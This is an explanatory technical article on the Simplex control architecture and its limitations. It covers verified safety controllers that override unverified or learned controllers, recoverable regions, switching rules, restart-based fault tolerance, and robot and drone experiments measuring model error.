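# Limitations and criticisms of Lui Sha's Simplex architecture for safe control

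## How Simplex works and what its guarantee assumes

Simplex is a way of building control software so that a machine can safely run a program that no one has verified. It uses two controllers. The *advanced controller* performs well but is too complicated to prove correct; it may be a large body of ordinary code or a neural network. The *safety controller* is simpler and less capable, and engineers have verified it. A small verified component, the *decision module*, leaves the advanced controller in control as long as the safety controller could still take over and keep the machine safe, and switches to the safety controller before that becomes impossible. Control engineers call the machine or process being controlled the *plant*. Its *state* is the list of numbers, such as position and speed, that describes it at one moment.

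The computer scientist Lui Sha designed Simplex. He worked at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh from 1986 to 1998 and then became a professor at the University of Illinois, according to the university's page *Lui Sha*.

### The problem it was built for

Simplex began as a tool for upgrading software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a better production process. The software change was small, but the line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the original code had left and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the line, at a cost of thousands of dollars.

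Engineers usually protected against computer failure by running copies of one program on several computers and taking the majority's output, but this made upgrades harder. Sha and colleagues called the problem the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues avoided this by letting the programs differ. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both meet the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran, and even if they introduced bugs, the pendulum's control could get better but not worse. In *The simplex architecture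 for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the method to a vapour-deposition process used in making semiconductors.

Running components that nobody can certify soon became a more important use of Simplex than upgrades, its first use. In the 2008 position paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. The patient is part of the control system and can't be verified, but the pump as a whole has to be certifiably safe.

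### Using simplicity to control complexity

The slogan is the title of the article in which Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. Foo, in a slide summary also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lists the three postulates behind the argument: complexity breeds bugs, the last bugs are harder to remove than the first, and every budget is finite. A simple formula satisfies the first two. If C is a program's complexity, E the effort spent on it and k a constant, the probability that it runs for a time t without failing is

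R(t) = e^(−kCt/E).

When a fixed budget is split evenly among three versions of a program, each gets a third of the effort. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's own, calculates the chance that a component that fails on average once in ten years will last fifteen. The formula gives 22% for a single version built with the whole budget. For three versions built with a third of the budget each, at least two of which must agree, it gives less than 0.1%. If half the budget goes to the component and half to a backup one-tenth as complex, the chance that at least one still works after fifteen years is about 75%.

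That arithmetic slightly overstates the backup's benefit because it assumes that failures are independent and the changeover is perfect. In Foo's account, Sha admitted that independent faults and a perfect acceptance test are hard to achieve in practice. Still, the gap is so wide that relaxing these assumptions is unlikely to reverse the result.

Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding or deleting items. They then check that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the output is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the answer is always correct and usually quick.

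A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a given movement of an aircraft's rudder is the right one. Sha instead judges the state the command would lead to. If the safety controller could still recover from that state, the command goes through, whether or not it is right. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

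### One control cycle

Control software works in short, regular periods, often a fraction of a second each. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, set out an order of work for a single processor:

1. The sensors supply the plant's current state.
2. The safety controller computes its command and writes it to the buffer that feeds the motors or brakes.
3. The advanced controller computes its own command.
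4. The decision module tests the advanced controller's command. It works out what would happen if the advanced controller drove for one more period and the safety controller drove from then on.
5. If no state along the way breaks a safety limit, the decision module replaces the waiting command with the advanced controller's. Otherwise the safety controller's command stands.

The test in step 4 relies on a *plant model*, the equations that predict how the plant's state will change. The *reachable set* contains every state that, according to the model, the plant could enter within a given time. The test for changing controllers is called the *switching rule*. Sha's earlier rule was more direct. It changed controllers when the measured state reached the edge of a region, typically an ellipsoid, that the designer had computed in advance.

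### The recoverable region, with a braking car

Abdi and colleagues call a state admissible if it violates no safety limit. Simplex is designed around the *recoverable region*, the smaller set of states from which the safety controller, if it takes over at once, keeps every future state admissible.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows the difference between admissible and recoverable states. Its state is its speed v and its distance d from the obstacle, and the safety controller only brakes fully, with deceleration a. The car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the recoverable region contains every state in which d is at least v²/(2a). With invented figures of 15 m/s for speed and 7.5 m/s² for braking, that distance is 15 m. At that speed, a car 14 m away is still in an admissible state because it has not hit the obstacle, but it cannot stop in time. Foo reports that Sha's article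 uses the same comparison to explain why the safety limit cannot serve as the switching rule, since a driver who waits until just before a wall to brake will hit it.

The control period adds to the distance. If the decision module checks every 0.1 s, the car covers another 1.5 m before the next check, so the safety controller has to take over at any check that finds the car closer than 16.5 m. This assumes a steady speed. If the advanced controller accelerated at 3 m/s² during that interval, it would raise the threshold to about 17.1 m, and the decision module has to allow for this because the advanced controller may do anything. Phan applied similar reasoning to a mobile robot, deriving conditions on the sensor readings that keep the robot safe until the next check, however it moves.

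If the designer misjudges the brakes, the safety controller takes over too early or too late, even ignoring the control period. A designer who allows for wet roads might assume a deceleration of only 5 m/s². The safety controller then takes over at 22.5 m, which on a dry road is 7.5 m earlier than necessary, and the advanced controller loses that stretch on every approach. If the designer instead assumes 7.5 m/s² and a wet road gives only 5, the safety controller takes over at 15 m, brakes as hard as it can, and hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 5 × 15), or about 8.7 m/s. The collision happens even though every component works as designed and the decision module switches at the distance the designer set, because the equations used to set that distance assumed stronger braking than the road allowed.

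### The guarantee as a conditional

Simplex guarantees that the plant will stay in admissible states whatever the advanced controller commands, provided that the plant starts in the recoverable region and the six assumptions below all hold.

1. *The plant model is accurate within known bounds.* Sha has conceded in print that this can fail. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, observe that a physical failure can change how the plant moves, so that the original design may no longer suit it, and they propose a modified architecture for such cases. Some plants have no precise model to begin with. For chemical processes, Foo notes, engineers might have to establish the recoverable region by experiment, which yields an estimate where the theory calls for a proof.

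2. *The safety controller is correct.* It must contain no error of logic or of programming. The Boeing example falls somewhat short of this, because Sha's grounds for trusting the older control laws are that they are simple, well understood and had over 25 years of use. That is good evidence, though of a different kind from a formal proof.

3. *The recoverable region is computed correctly.* A region that is too small wastes performance, and one that is too large includes states from which the safety controller cannot save the plant. Aviation has turned this into a procedure. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe an industry standard for *runtime assurance*, the wider family of methods that monitor an unverified component and override it when needed, and they trace the idea to Simplex. Designers go through the conditions in which the unverified component is meant to operate.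 For each they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing they must build it or forbid operation there.

4. *The switching rule acts in time.* The delay depends on the hardware as well as the rule. Sha and colleagues also built a version with three computers, in which two can vote to remove the one in charge. They proved that removal takes at most twice the longest sampling period once a violation is detectable. With a period of 0.1 s, the car above would travel 3 m in that time.

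5. *The measured state is right.* Sha and colleagues wrote in 1995 that they "assume that the plant states are observable and controllable", and Abdi and colleagues assume that faults do not alter sensor readings. Laboratory experience was less kind. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes a test track at Illinois where model cars sometimes collided and the vision system that located them was flawed. Crenshaw used a Simplex design to improve the vision system itself. In trials it then reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time, and it also passed on how confident it was, so that other software could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

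6. *The trusted software runs in every cycle.* A correct safety controller is of no use in a cycle in which the computer fails to run it.

Sha's own list of what engineers must verify is shorter. The unverified software must not be able to corrupt the trusted parts, and the trusted parts must run on time and work despite every fault the designers have agreed to consider. The list covers only the computer and omits the accuracy of the plant model and the sensors, although the test of the resulting state depends on both.

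### When the operating system fails

Engineers have made the most direct progress on the sixth assumption. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) points out that in many early Simplex systems, both controllers and the decision module share one processor and one operating system. The decision module catches bad commands from the advanced controller, but it needs the operating system to run, and so does the safety controller. If a fault crashes the operating system, both stop, and the plant has no working controller.

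Sha's group anticipated part of this danger in the 1995 design, which normally gave each subsystem its own area of memory and could give the safety controller priority for processor time. Neither measure helps if the operating system that enforces it breaks down. The three-computer version could survive even a malicious user with full control of one machine, but its proof covers only failures confined to one computer, not an operating-system bug that affects all three at once.

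*System-level Simplex* moves the trusted parts off the shared computer. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) generated hardware code for these parts so that they would keep working through faults in the operating system or the main microprocessor. Bak and colleagues tested the design by injecting faults into an inverted pendulum system and a cardiac pacemaker. The design requires extra hardware. Jagtap and colleagues argue that a spare core on an ordinary multicore chip is not enough, because a fault in a core with high privileges can upset the power and clock settings of the whole chip, so full isolation requires two separate boards.

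Restart-based designs keep the single computer and allow for occasional crashes. A watchdog, a hardware timer that the software must reset in time, reboots the computer if a trusted task has not run. The computer then reloads all its software from read-only memory. Abdi and colleagues worked out the conditions under which the safety controller can run again after a reboot and still meet its deadline, so that the interruption does not affect the plant.

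Jagtap and colleagues allow for longer interruptions. During a reboot the motors or brakes hold the last command they received, so the decision module approves a command only if the plant will be in the recoverable region after one control period, will be there again after any reboot that follows, and will break no safety limit in between. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom. The recoverable region shrinks as the reboot gets longer, and for some plants it disappears. The car at 15 m/s would travel 9 m with no new command during the 0.1 s control period and a half-second reboot, so the takeover distance grows from 16.5 m to 24 m.

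Both restart designs assume that the computer stays up long enough after each reboot for the safety controller to act, so a fault that recurs at every start defeats them. They also assume that a fault can stop the trusted software's output but cannot alter it. A safety controller that kept running and issued wrong commands on schedule would never trigger the watchdog.

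## What formal analysis shows about the safety controller, the recoverable region and switching

Keeping the trusted software running helps only if that software is correct. Given a plant model, designers can in principle determine mathematically whether the safety controller works, how large its recoverable region is and how early the decision module must act. Engineers have a standard calculation for linear plants, but they have to approximate for most of the machines that people want to control with neural networks, which reduces either performance or certainty.

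### The classical calculation

In a linear plant model the state x changes at the rate ẋ = Ax + Bu, where u is the command and A and B are fixed matrices. A linear safety controller computes its command as u = Kx, so while it is in charge the plant obeys ẋ = (A + BK)x. The designer looks for a symmetric matrix P with two properties. The quantity x′Px must be positive for every state except zero, which makes P *positive definite*, and it must fall along every trajectory. Its rate of change is

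x′[(A + BK)′P + P(A + BK)]x,

so it falls everywhere if the matrix in square brackets is negative definite. Standard software can find such a P.

The states with x′Px ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. Because x′Px only falls, a plant that starts inside the ellipsoid stays there. If the whole ellipsoid lies within the safety limits, every state in it is recoverable. The ellipsoid lies within a limit of the form a′x ≤ 1 exactly when a′P⁻¹a ≤ 1. Among the matrices that pass these tests, the designer picks the one whose ellipsoid has the largest volume. At runtime the decision module only computes x′Px and compares it with a threshold, which takes almost no time even on a small processor.

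A cart on a track shows how the method works and how it can exclude recoverable states. The cart must stay within 1 m of the centre and below 1 m/s, and the safety controller commands an acceleration of −p − v, where p is position and v is speed. If P is the identity matrix, x′Px is p² + v², and its rate of change is 2pv + 2v(−p − v) = −2v². This is never positive, so a state that starts inside the circle p² + v² ≤ 1 stays there. The circle is also the largest ellipse that fits inside the square formed by the limits. If the cart is at −0.9 m and moving towards the centre at 0.9 m/s, its state is outside the circle, so the decision module takes control away from the advanced controller. The switch is unnecessary because the safety controller could still bring the cart to rest without breaking a limit.

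The circle fills π/4 of the square, or about 79%. With four state variables the largest ellipsoid fills π²/32 of the box of limits, about 31%, and with eight it fills π⁴/6144, about 1.6%. The share falls because each added variable gives the box more corners, which the ellipsoid does not cover. These illustrative figures overstate how much of the recoverable region the ellipsoid misses, because that region is itself smaller than the box. For example, a cart at +0.9 m moving outwards at 0.9 m/s is still within its limits, but under the same safety controller it would run on to about 1.15 m.

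The calculation also requires a linear plant and linear limits, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Engineers have no direct method of building a trusted safety controller and decision module for nonlinear plants and limits, and Mehmood and colleagues think this has kept Simplex from wider use.

### Verifying a realistic safety controller

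Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified safety controller and a correct switching rule. Designers skip the verification because it is hard to show that the safety controller will keep the plant safe indefinitely.

Engineers usually show that a safety controller is safe by computing the set of states the plant can reach under it, step by step, until the set stops growing. If the finished set contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe from every state in it. But for plants that combine continuous motion with discrete modes, such as a valve that is open or shut, no algorithm can compute the exact set in every case. Verification tools therefore enclose the set in simple shapes, such as boxes, which also contain some states the plant could never reach.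 Each step starts from the previous enlarged shape and adds more of these states. The computed set may eventually include an unsafe state that the real plant would never enter, or it may never stop growing. In either case, the tool cannot confirm that a safe controller is safe, or can confirm it only for a small region.

Some designers estimate the recoverable region by sampling instead. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a Simplex controller for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. They ran 1,190,700 simulations of the safety controller from different starting states. From the states they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m. When they tested the whole system on a track with sharp corners, one version strayed 0.936 m, because the random paths in the simulations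 had included no corners that sharp. The robot stayed within its limit only because the simulated maximum had left 0.319 m to spare.

Other designs keep the structure of Simplex but lose its guarantee because their safety controller is unverified. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) used a driving simulator's built-in autopilot as the safety controller, and that autopilot failed several runs on its own.

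### Proofs on demand

Maderbacher and colleagues address their own criticism by doing the proof gradually. They verify the safety controller for a small starting region and use the advanced controller's behaviour to decide which other states to check. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the plant outside the region, the software works out where the safety controller would take the plant from there. If every path avoids unsafe states and leads either back into the region or into a new set that the plant never leaves, the software adds those states to the region and allows the command. If the proof fails, the software can search for a patch, a short series of commands that would bring the plant back, and add it to the safety controller after verifying it.

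Maderbacher and colleagues tested this on a simulated car driving the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. On a desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute, a proof on demand took less than a second, and an ordinary switching test took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many proofs, and later laps needed about 40 each. The designer also has to choose how large a neighbourhood each proof covers. In 15,000 control cycles, the smallest setting led to 2,945 extensions of the region and 123 interventions by the safety controller. A setting four times as large cut the extensions to 803, but more of the attempted proofs failed and the interventions rose to 268. Patching was much slower, taking 4 hours of computing for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for ten laps of Silverstone, so they recommend doing it in simulation before the system goes into service.

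Many machines need a new command every few hundredths of a second, before a proof can be finished. The safety controller runs the machine meanwhile, and the software uses the result the next time the same situation arises. The race car is also an easy test. Its model lets the speed change instantly, so unlike the braking car it needs no distance to stop. A second test uses two connected water tanks, which respond slowly but have only two state variables.

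### Checking commands instead of the controller

Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex does not require a verified safety controller. In each control period, the advanced controller proposes one command and the safety controller adds a series of commands to follow it. The decision module simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the plant stays within its limits throughout and would remain there if the last command were repeated forever. If the module accepts the sequence, it carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it rejects the sequence or cannot finish the check in time, it continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

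The safety proof is a short induction. The decision module starts with a stored sequence that is permanently safe, such as every aircraft flying in its own circle. It replaces a stored sequence only with another permanently safe one, so it always has one to follow, however badly both controllers perform.

In one case study, twelve simulated robots on the rim of a circle had to cross to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and the robots never came closer than 1.724 units, against a required 1.7. In the other, the safety controller for a group of simulated F-16s was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, two passed 175 feet apart under the networks alone, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the runtime check, the closest approach was 1,602 feet.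 With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours and kept them 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet on much straighter courses. Black-Box Simplex also kept fifteen aircraft, with 240 state variables in total, at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

That last gap is six inches more than the 1,500 feet the decision module enforced. The module could leave so small a margin because the simulations used the same aircraft model as its check. With real aircraft, safety would depend on the 1,000 feet between the enforced distance and a near collision. Mehmood and colleagues accept that the method needs an accurate model, but do not think this is too demanding, since classical Simplex needs one too.

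Simulation speed also limits how far ahead the module can check. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a single processor would simulate fifteen aircraft at under four times real time. With a decision due every two seconds, the module could look only about seven seconds ahead. It would need several processors or faster code to check a crossing that takes nearly two minutes.

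Black-Box Simplex also shifts what must be proved correct to the decision module, which is not always easy to get right. In the robot study, the module treats a sequence as permanently safe if the robots keep their distance while it lasts and their straight-line paths never cross afterwards. But two robots travelling in opposite directions along parallel lines 1 unit apart pass this test and will still come closer than the required 1.7 units. The simulated robots never got into that position, but if they had, the safety proof would not have applied, because it assumes a correct decision module.

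### Faster reachable sets

A less radical option is to keep the verified safety controller and compute its reachable set quickly enough to use in every control period. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), which shares its title with a 2014 conference paper by Bak, Johnson, Caccamo and Sha, combined the ellipsoid method with a reachability calculation at runtime. On an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, this combination could verify a region more than twice as large as the earlier approach could, and the calculation ran on small embedded processors.

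In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan applied this to two real drones flying in one vertical plane. Eight numbers describe the pair: two components of velocity and a roll angle for each drone, and two components of the distance between them. The method starts with a small ellipsoid of the classical kind, around a state in which the drones hover at a safe distance from each other. For each moment of the next second, the software then works out a box that contains every state the drones could reach under the safety controller. The drones may go far outside the ellipsoid as long as the box will lie wholly inside it at some point in that second. The onboard computer calculated the reachable set in less than 5 milliseconds and updated the commands 100 times a second. In flight, the method kept the drones apart when an unsafe controller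 ordered both to the same spot.

The method checks every corner of the box, which has 2ⁿ corners for n state variables. That makes 256 for the two drones and 65,536 for a system with twice as many variables. To cover model error, Llanes and colleagues also allowed for unexplained accelerations of no more than 0.0001 m/s², about a hundred-thousandth of gravity. The air stirred up by the rotors almost certainly caused larger ones. The flight shows that the calculation is fast enough, but the guarantee covers calmer conditions than those in which the drones flew. A realistic allowance would make the boxes larger, and the advanced controller would lose some of the freedom it had gained.

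### When to take over

As in the braking car example, the decision module has to act before the plant reaches the edge of the recoverable region. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) derive the margin needed for groups of robots. They describe the region by a function h(x) that is positive inside it and zero on its boundary. For the current state, they find the fastest rate at which any command could make h fall, and multiply it by the length of the period to get a margin λ. The safety controller takes over when h drops below λ.

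The rule uses the worst rate at the start of the period, but the rate can get worse before the period ends. For the braking car, accelerating at 3 m/s², the rule gives a takeover distance of 17.10 m, while an exact calculation gives 17.12 m. The difference is only 2 cm, but a strict proof has to use the worst rate in any state the plant could reach during the period, which again requires a reachable set.

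Jäger and colleagues used a simpler margin. Their robot moves at up to 1 m/s, or 0.05 m per control period, so they subtracted 0.05 m from the 0.681 m from their analysis and switched at 0.631 m. This margin allows for the robot's movement but not for its turning, which can reach 0.025 radians per period.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, work at NASA and put the whole argument through a computer proof checker. Their general rule leaves the engineer with three things to prove:

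1. The plant starts in a safe state, and either the advanced controller may drive or the safety controller can take over.
2. Whatever the advanced controller does between two checks, the plant stays safe, and if the next check fails, the safety controller can still take over.
3. From any state in which it takes over, the safety controller keeps the plant safe for as long as it runs.

In one example, a drone follows another and must not get too close. The designers discovered only by attempting the proof that it required a limit on the time between the monitor's checks. That limit is the difference between the highest and lowest permitted speeds, divided by the braking deceleration. With speeds of 5 to 15 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², for instance, the monitor would have to check at least every 2 seconds.

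The check may also run late. In the control cycle described earlier, the safety controller's command is already in the buffer, so a late check reduces performance but does not compromise safety. Black-Box Simplex falls back on its stored command sequence, which was fixed in advance and cannot correct for disturbances, so uncertainty about the plant's position can grow with each command used. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues concede in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that the design does not suit systems in which the check often runs out of time, because performance suffers too much.

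### Abrupt changes of command

Two reasonable controllers may issue very different commands at the moment of takeover. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, cite a pacemaker that jumps from 65 to 120 beats per minute when control switches, which can make the patient dizzy. They replace the switch with a weighted average of the two commands. Classical Simplex gives one controller a weight of 1 and the other 0. In their version, a program trained by trial and error adjusts the weights during operation. On a small model car, this led to 60% fewer departures from the track than with the learned controller alone.

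Reducing the number of departures does not guarantee that there will be none. A proof about the safety controller does not cover a mixture of its commands with another controller's. If one controller would steer left around an obstacle and the other right, averaging their commands would steer straight into it. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore restrict the method to systems that can tolerate some violations of their limits. To restore the guarantee, the decision module would have to check the blended command. Sheikhi and colleagues move in this direction by building blending into the decision module of Black-Box Simplex, to reduce the loss of performance when a group of robots has to switch.

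### Handing control back

Simplex has no standard rule for reverse switching, which returns control from the safety controller to the advanced controller. Luo and colleagues complain that Simplex designs usually switch only one way, so the safety controller stays in charge long after the danger has passed. That is too sweeping, since any design that tests the advanced controller's command afresh in each period returns control as soon as a command passes. But such designs may switch back and forth. In Maderbacher and colleagues' water tanks, an advanced controller that tried to keep the tanks full alternated rapidly with the safety controller when the water was just below the brim. Besides wasting effort, rapid alternation can destabilise a plant that either controller alone would steady.

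One remedy is to require a larger margin for return than for takeover. In the distributed design of Mehmood and colleagues, control goes back only when h exceeds m times λ, with m greater than 1, so that the plant should need several periods to return to the takeover point. Another is a *dwell time*, a minimum period for which the safety controller must stay in charge. Jäger and colleagues set theirs to 12.45 seconds, the longest time the robot had needed to settle in any simulation from the recoverable region. At the safety controller's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m in that time, and the sides of their square-cornered track were only 7.5 and 10 m long. The learned controller alone averaged 0.730 m/s but broke the 1 m limit. The safety controller alone averaged 0.490 m/s and the combined system 0.492 m/s, so the dwell time lost nearly all of the learned controller's speed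 advantage. A shorter dwell time, based on the average time between switches, might recover some of it, but Jäger and colleagues warn that this would need stricter monitoring.

Two-way switching also adds a fourth condition to Slagel and colleagues' proof. Whenever the safety controller's monitor allows a return to the advanced controller, the advanced controller's monitor must also accept the state. A separate rule establishes only that some run of the system returns to the advanced controller, not that every run does.

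Luo and colleagues treat the decision of when to return control as a planning problem. Before handing back control, their software simulates hundreds of possible futures, with changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults, and penalizes frequent switching. It has time to do this because the safety controller is driving in the meantime. In simulated driving without sensor faults, it handed back control less often on all four tracks than a version that looked only one step ahead. On the first track, it did so 2.4 times per run instead of 4.5. The decision to take over must be made more quickly. In the experiments, a neural network trained on records of earlier simulated drives made that decision. The design allows a formal check at that point, but Luo and colleagues did not supply one.

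## What robot experiments show about model error and learned controllers

A safety proof applies to a real machine only as far as the plant model matches the machine. The difference between predicted and actual motion is called *model error*. Robot experiments show how large this error can be and how much margin designers need to allow for it.

### A certified robot leaves its path

The clearest measurements come from the group whose delivery robot had the 12.45-second dwell time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replaced that design's sampled simulations with a proof and then tested the proof on hardware. The robot again had to stay within 1 m of its path. Its state has two numbers, the distance e from the path and the error θ in its heading. If v is its speed, ω its turning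 rate and κ the curvature of the path, the plant model is

ė = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω − vκ cos θ/(1 − κe).

The model leaves out wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits, so in theory the safety controller can change the robot's speed and turning rate instantly.

Jäger and colleagues certified two safety controllers, one designed for 1 m/s and the other for 1.5 m/s. For each, they found a small ellipsoid of states from which the robot settles onto the path. They divided the other states into cells and computed the reachable set from each. A cell counts as recoverable if the robot stays within 1 m of the path and enters the ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds. They repeated this for narrow ranges of curvature, so that the decision module could use only the cells that are recoverable on the bends just ahead. Control returns to the advanced controller once the state is well inside the ellipsoid, with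 no fixed dwell time.

Jäger and colleagues tried 24 configurations, and verifying one took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The slower controller had 752 safe cells. With the same number of divisions per variable, a plant with four state variables instead of two would have about 565,000. They leave larger systems to future work.

To test the design, they injected faults that reversed the advanced controller's steering. The decision module looked one control period (0.05 s) ahead. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m. They then moved to a physics simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally to the real robot on circular paths. With the same one-period rule, the real robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 m, depending on the safety controller and the curve. Looking further ahead helped:

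| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, physics simulator | Largest deviation, real robot | Violations on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 takeovers |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 takeovers |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 takeovers |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 takeovers |

With a ten-period look-ahead, the decision module checks whether the safety controller could still recover if the robot followed its present command for another half second. The extra time makes up for what the model omits, such as the brief time a real robot needs to stop turning the wrong way. It also reduces performance, because the decision module rejects commands that would be harmful only if they lasted half a second, even if the advanced controller was about to correct them. With a fifteen-period look-ahead,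 the robot never used the outer 0.32 m of the metre it was allowed.

All three violations at ten periods happened when the decision module could choose between the two safety controllers and switched directly to the faster one during a recovery. Either controller alone kept the robot within its limit. The violations occurred even though, in theory, adding a second controller can only enlarge the recoverable region.

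Choosing the look-ahead by trial weakens the proof. The proof needs only one period if the model is right. The other fourteen compensate for an error that nobody has bounded, and a heavier load or wet pavement could require more. Tests in the physics simulator had suggested ten periods, which turned out to be too few on the real robot. Seventy takeovers without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. Jäger and colleagues describe the tuning as heuristic and propose putting slip, delay and acceleration limits into the verified model instead. They also had to estimate the path's curvature over a longer stretch on the robot than in the idealised simulation, to keep noise from causing false takeovers. They acknowledge that this can underestimate the curvature of a sharp bend, in which case the decision module checks the wrong cells.

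In a final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human operator drove the robot around an urban track, with a look-ahead of twelve periods. Over three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 m. Not counting takeovers caused by the path's endpoints, the safety controllers took over three times, for about a second at most. This shows that the design interferes little with a competent driver. The test is weak evidence that twelve periods would be enough for a bad driver, because the network never came close to the limit.

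### Estimating the error during operation

A safety controller can estimate the model error and correct for it instead of relying on a guessed margin. In *L1Simplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2013) used a technique called L1 adaptive control to let Simplex cope with physical failures as well as software faults. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes the technique's three parts. A predictor runs alongside the plant. At every sampling instant, the controller uses the gap between the predicted and measured states to update its estimate of the model error. It then works out which part of the error its commands can counteract, filters out rapid fluctuations in that part, and adds the resulting correction to its command.

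These designs can still handle only limited error. According to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), L1Simplex handles bounded uncertainty that enters the model linearly, and the later RSimplex extends the idea to nonlinear uncertainty.

An adaptive controller is also limited by what the motors and brakes can do. If the car in the earlier example starts braking at its dry-road distance on a wet road, the controller will detect that the car is slowing too little and command more braking, but the tyres can't provide any more grip.

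*SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) addresses model error by storing vehicle models for different surfaces, such as dry, wet, snowy and icy roads. The safety controller uses the model that matches the road, and L1 control corrects the remaining error. If the car leaves its safety limits or the estimated error grows too large, the software fits a new model to recent sensor data. The decision module also monitors the estimated error, so it can switch to the safety controller when the model becomes unreliable, even if the car's position and speed don't yet require it. Mao and colleagues demonstrated the design on the AutoRally research vehicle, but they assume that the car's sensors identify the driving environment accurately. If the sensors misidentify ice as wet asphalt, the safety controller starts with the wrong model.

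### Controllers that learn during operation

Classical Simplex treats the advanced controller as a black box, so a neural network that makes a dangerous mistake will make it again when it regains control. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the network while the safety controller drives. The network keeps proposing commands, and the software simulates each one for a single time step. A command that would take the plant out of the recoverable region earns a large penalty, and any other earns a reward based on performance. The network's commands do not reach the plant during retraining, so safety does not depend on whether the training works.

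Phan and colleagues used a simulated inverted pendulum to compare two ways of retraining a network after the safety controller overrides it. Some networks learned from the safety controller's replacement commands, and others learned from their own rejected commands, each paired with a penalty. After a million training steps, the researchers tested each network from 1,000 random starting states. Every test of the first group ended in an unrecoverable command, and no test of the second group did. However, the retraining examples come from the plant model, so a network can learn to avoid only the dangers that the model predicts.

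Sha and colleagues have since moved the learning onto the machine. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) call the advanced controller the student and the safety controller the teacher. When the student nears the edge of its safety region, the teacher takes control for a set number of periods, and the student's training data record the teacher's commands in place of the student's. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) keep separate records of when the student and the teacher are in control. The closer the plant is to its limits, the more the student trains on the teacher's record. Phan's pendulum result suggests that learning from a safety controller's commands should work badly, but the designs differ in too many ways to tell why it worked in these systems.

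The teacher in Real-DRL does not rely on one fixed model. At each takeover it goes through these steps:

1. It reads the plant's current state s and updates the matrices A and B of a linear model for that state.
2. It sets a nearby target, χs, with χ between 0 and 1, which lies back inside the region where the student may drive.
3. It solves a set of matrix inequalities to find a control law for a small region around the target, which Mao and colleagues call a patch.
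4. It steers towards the target and then returns control to the student.

This is the ellipsoid calculation from the previous section, repeated for each emergency. Cao and colleagues reported that their version usually took 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, and they ran it continuously so that a control law would be ready when the teacher took over.

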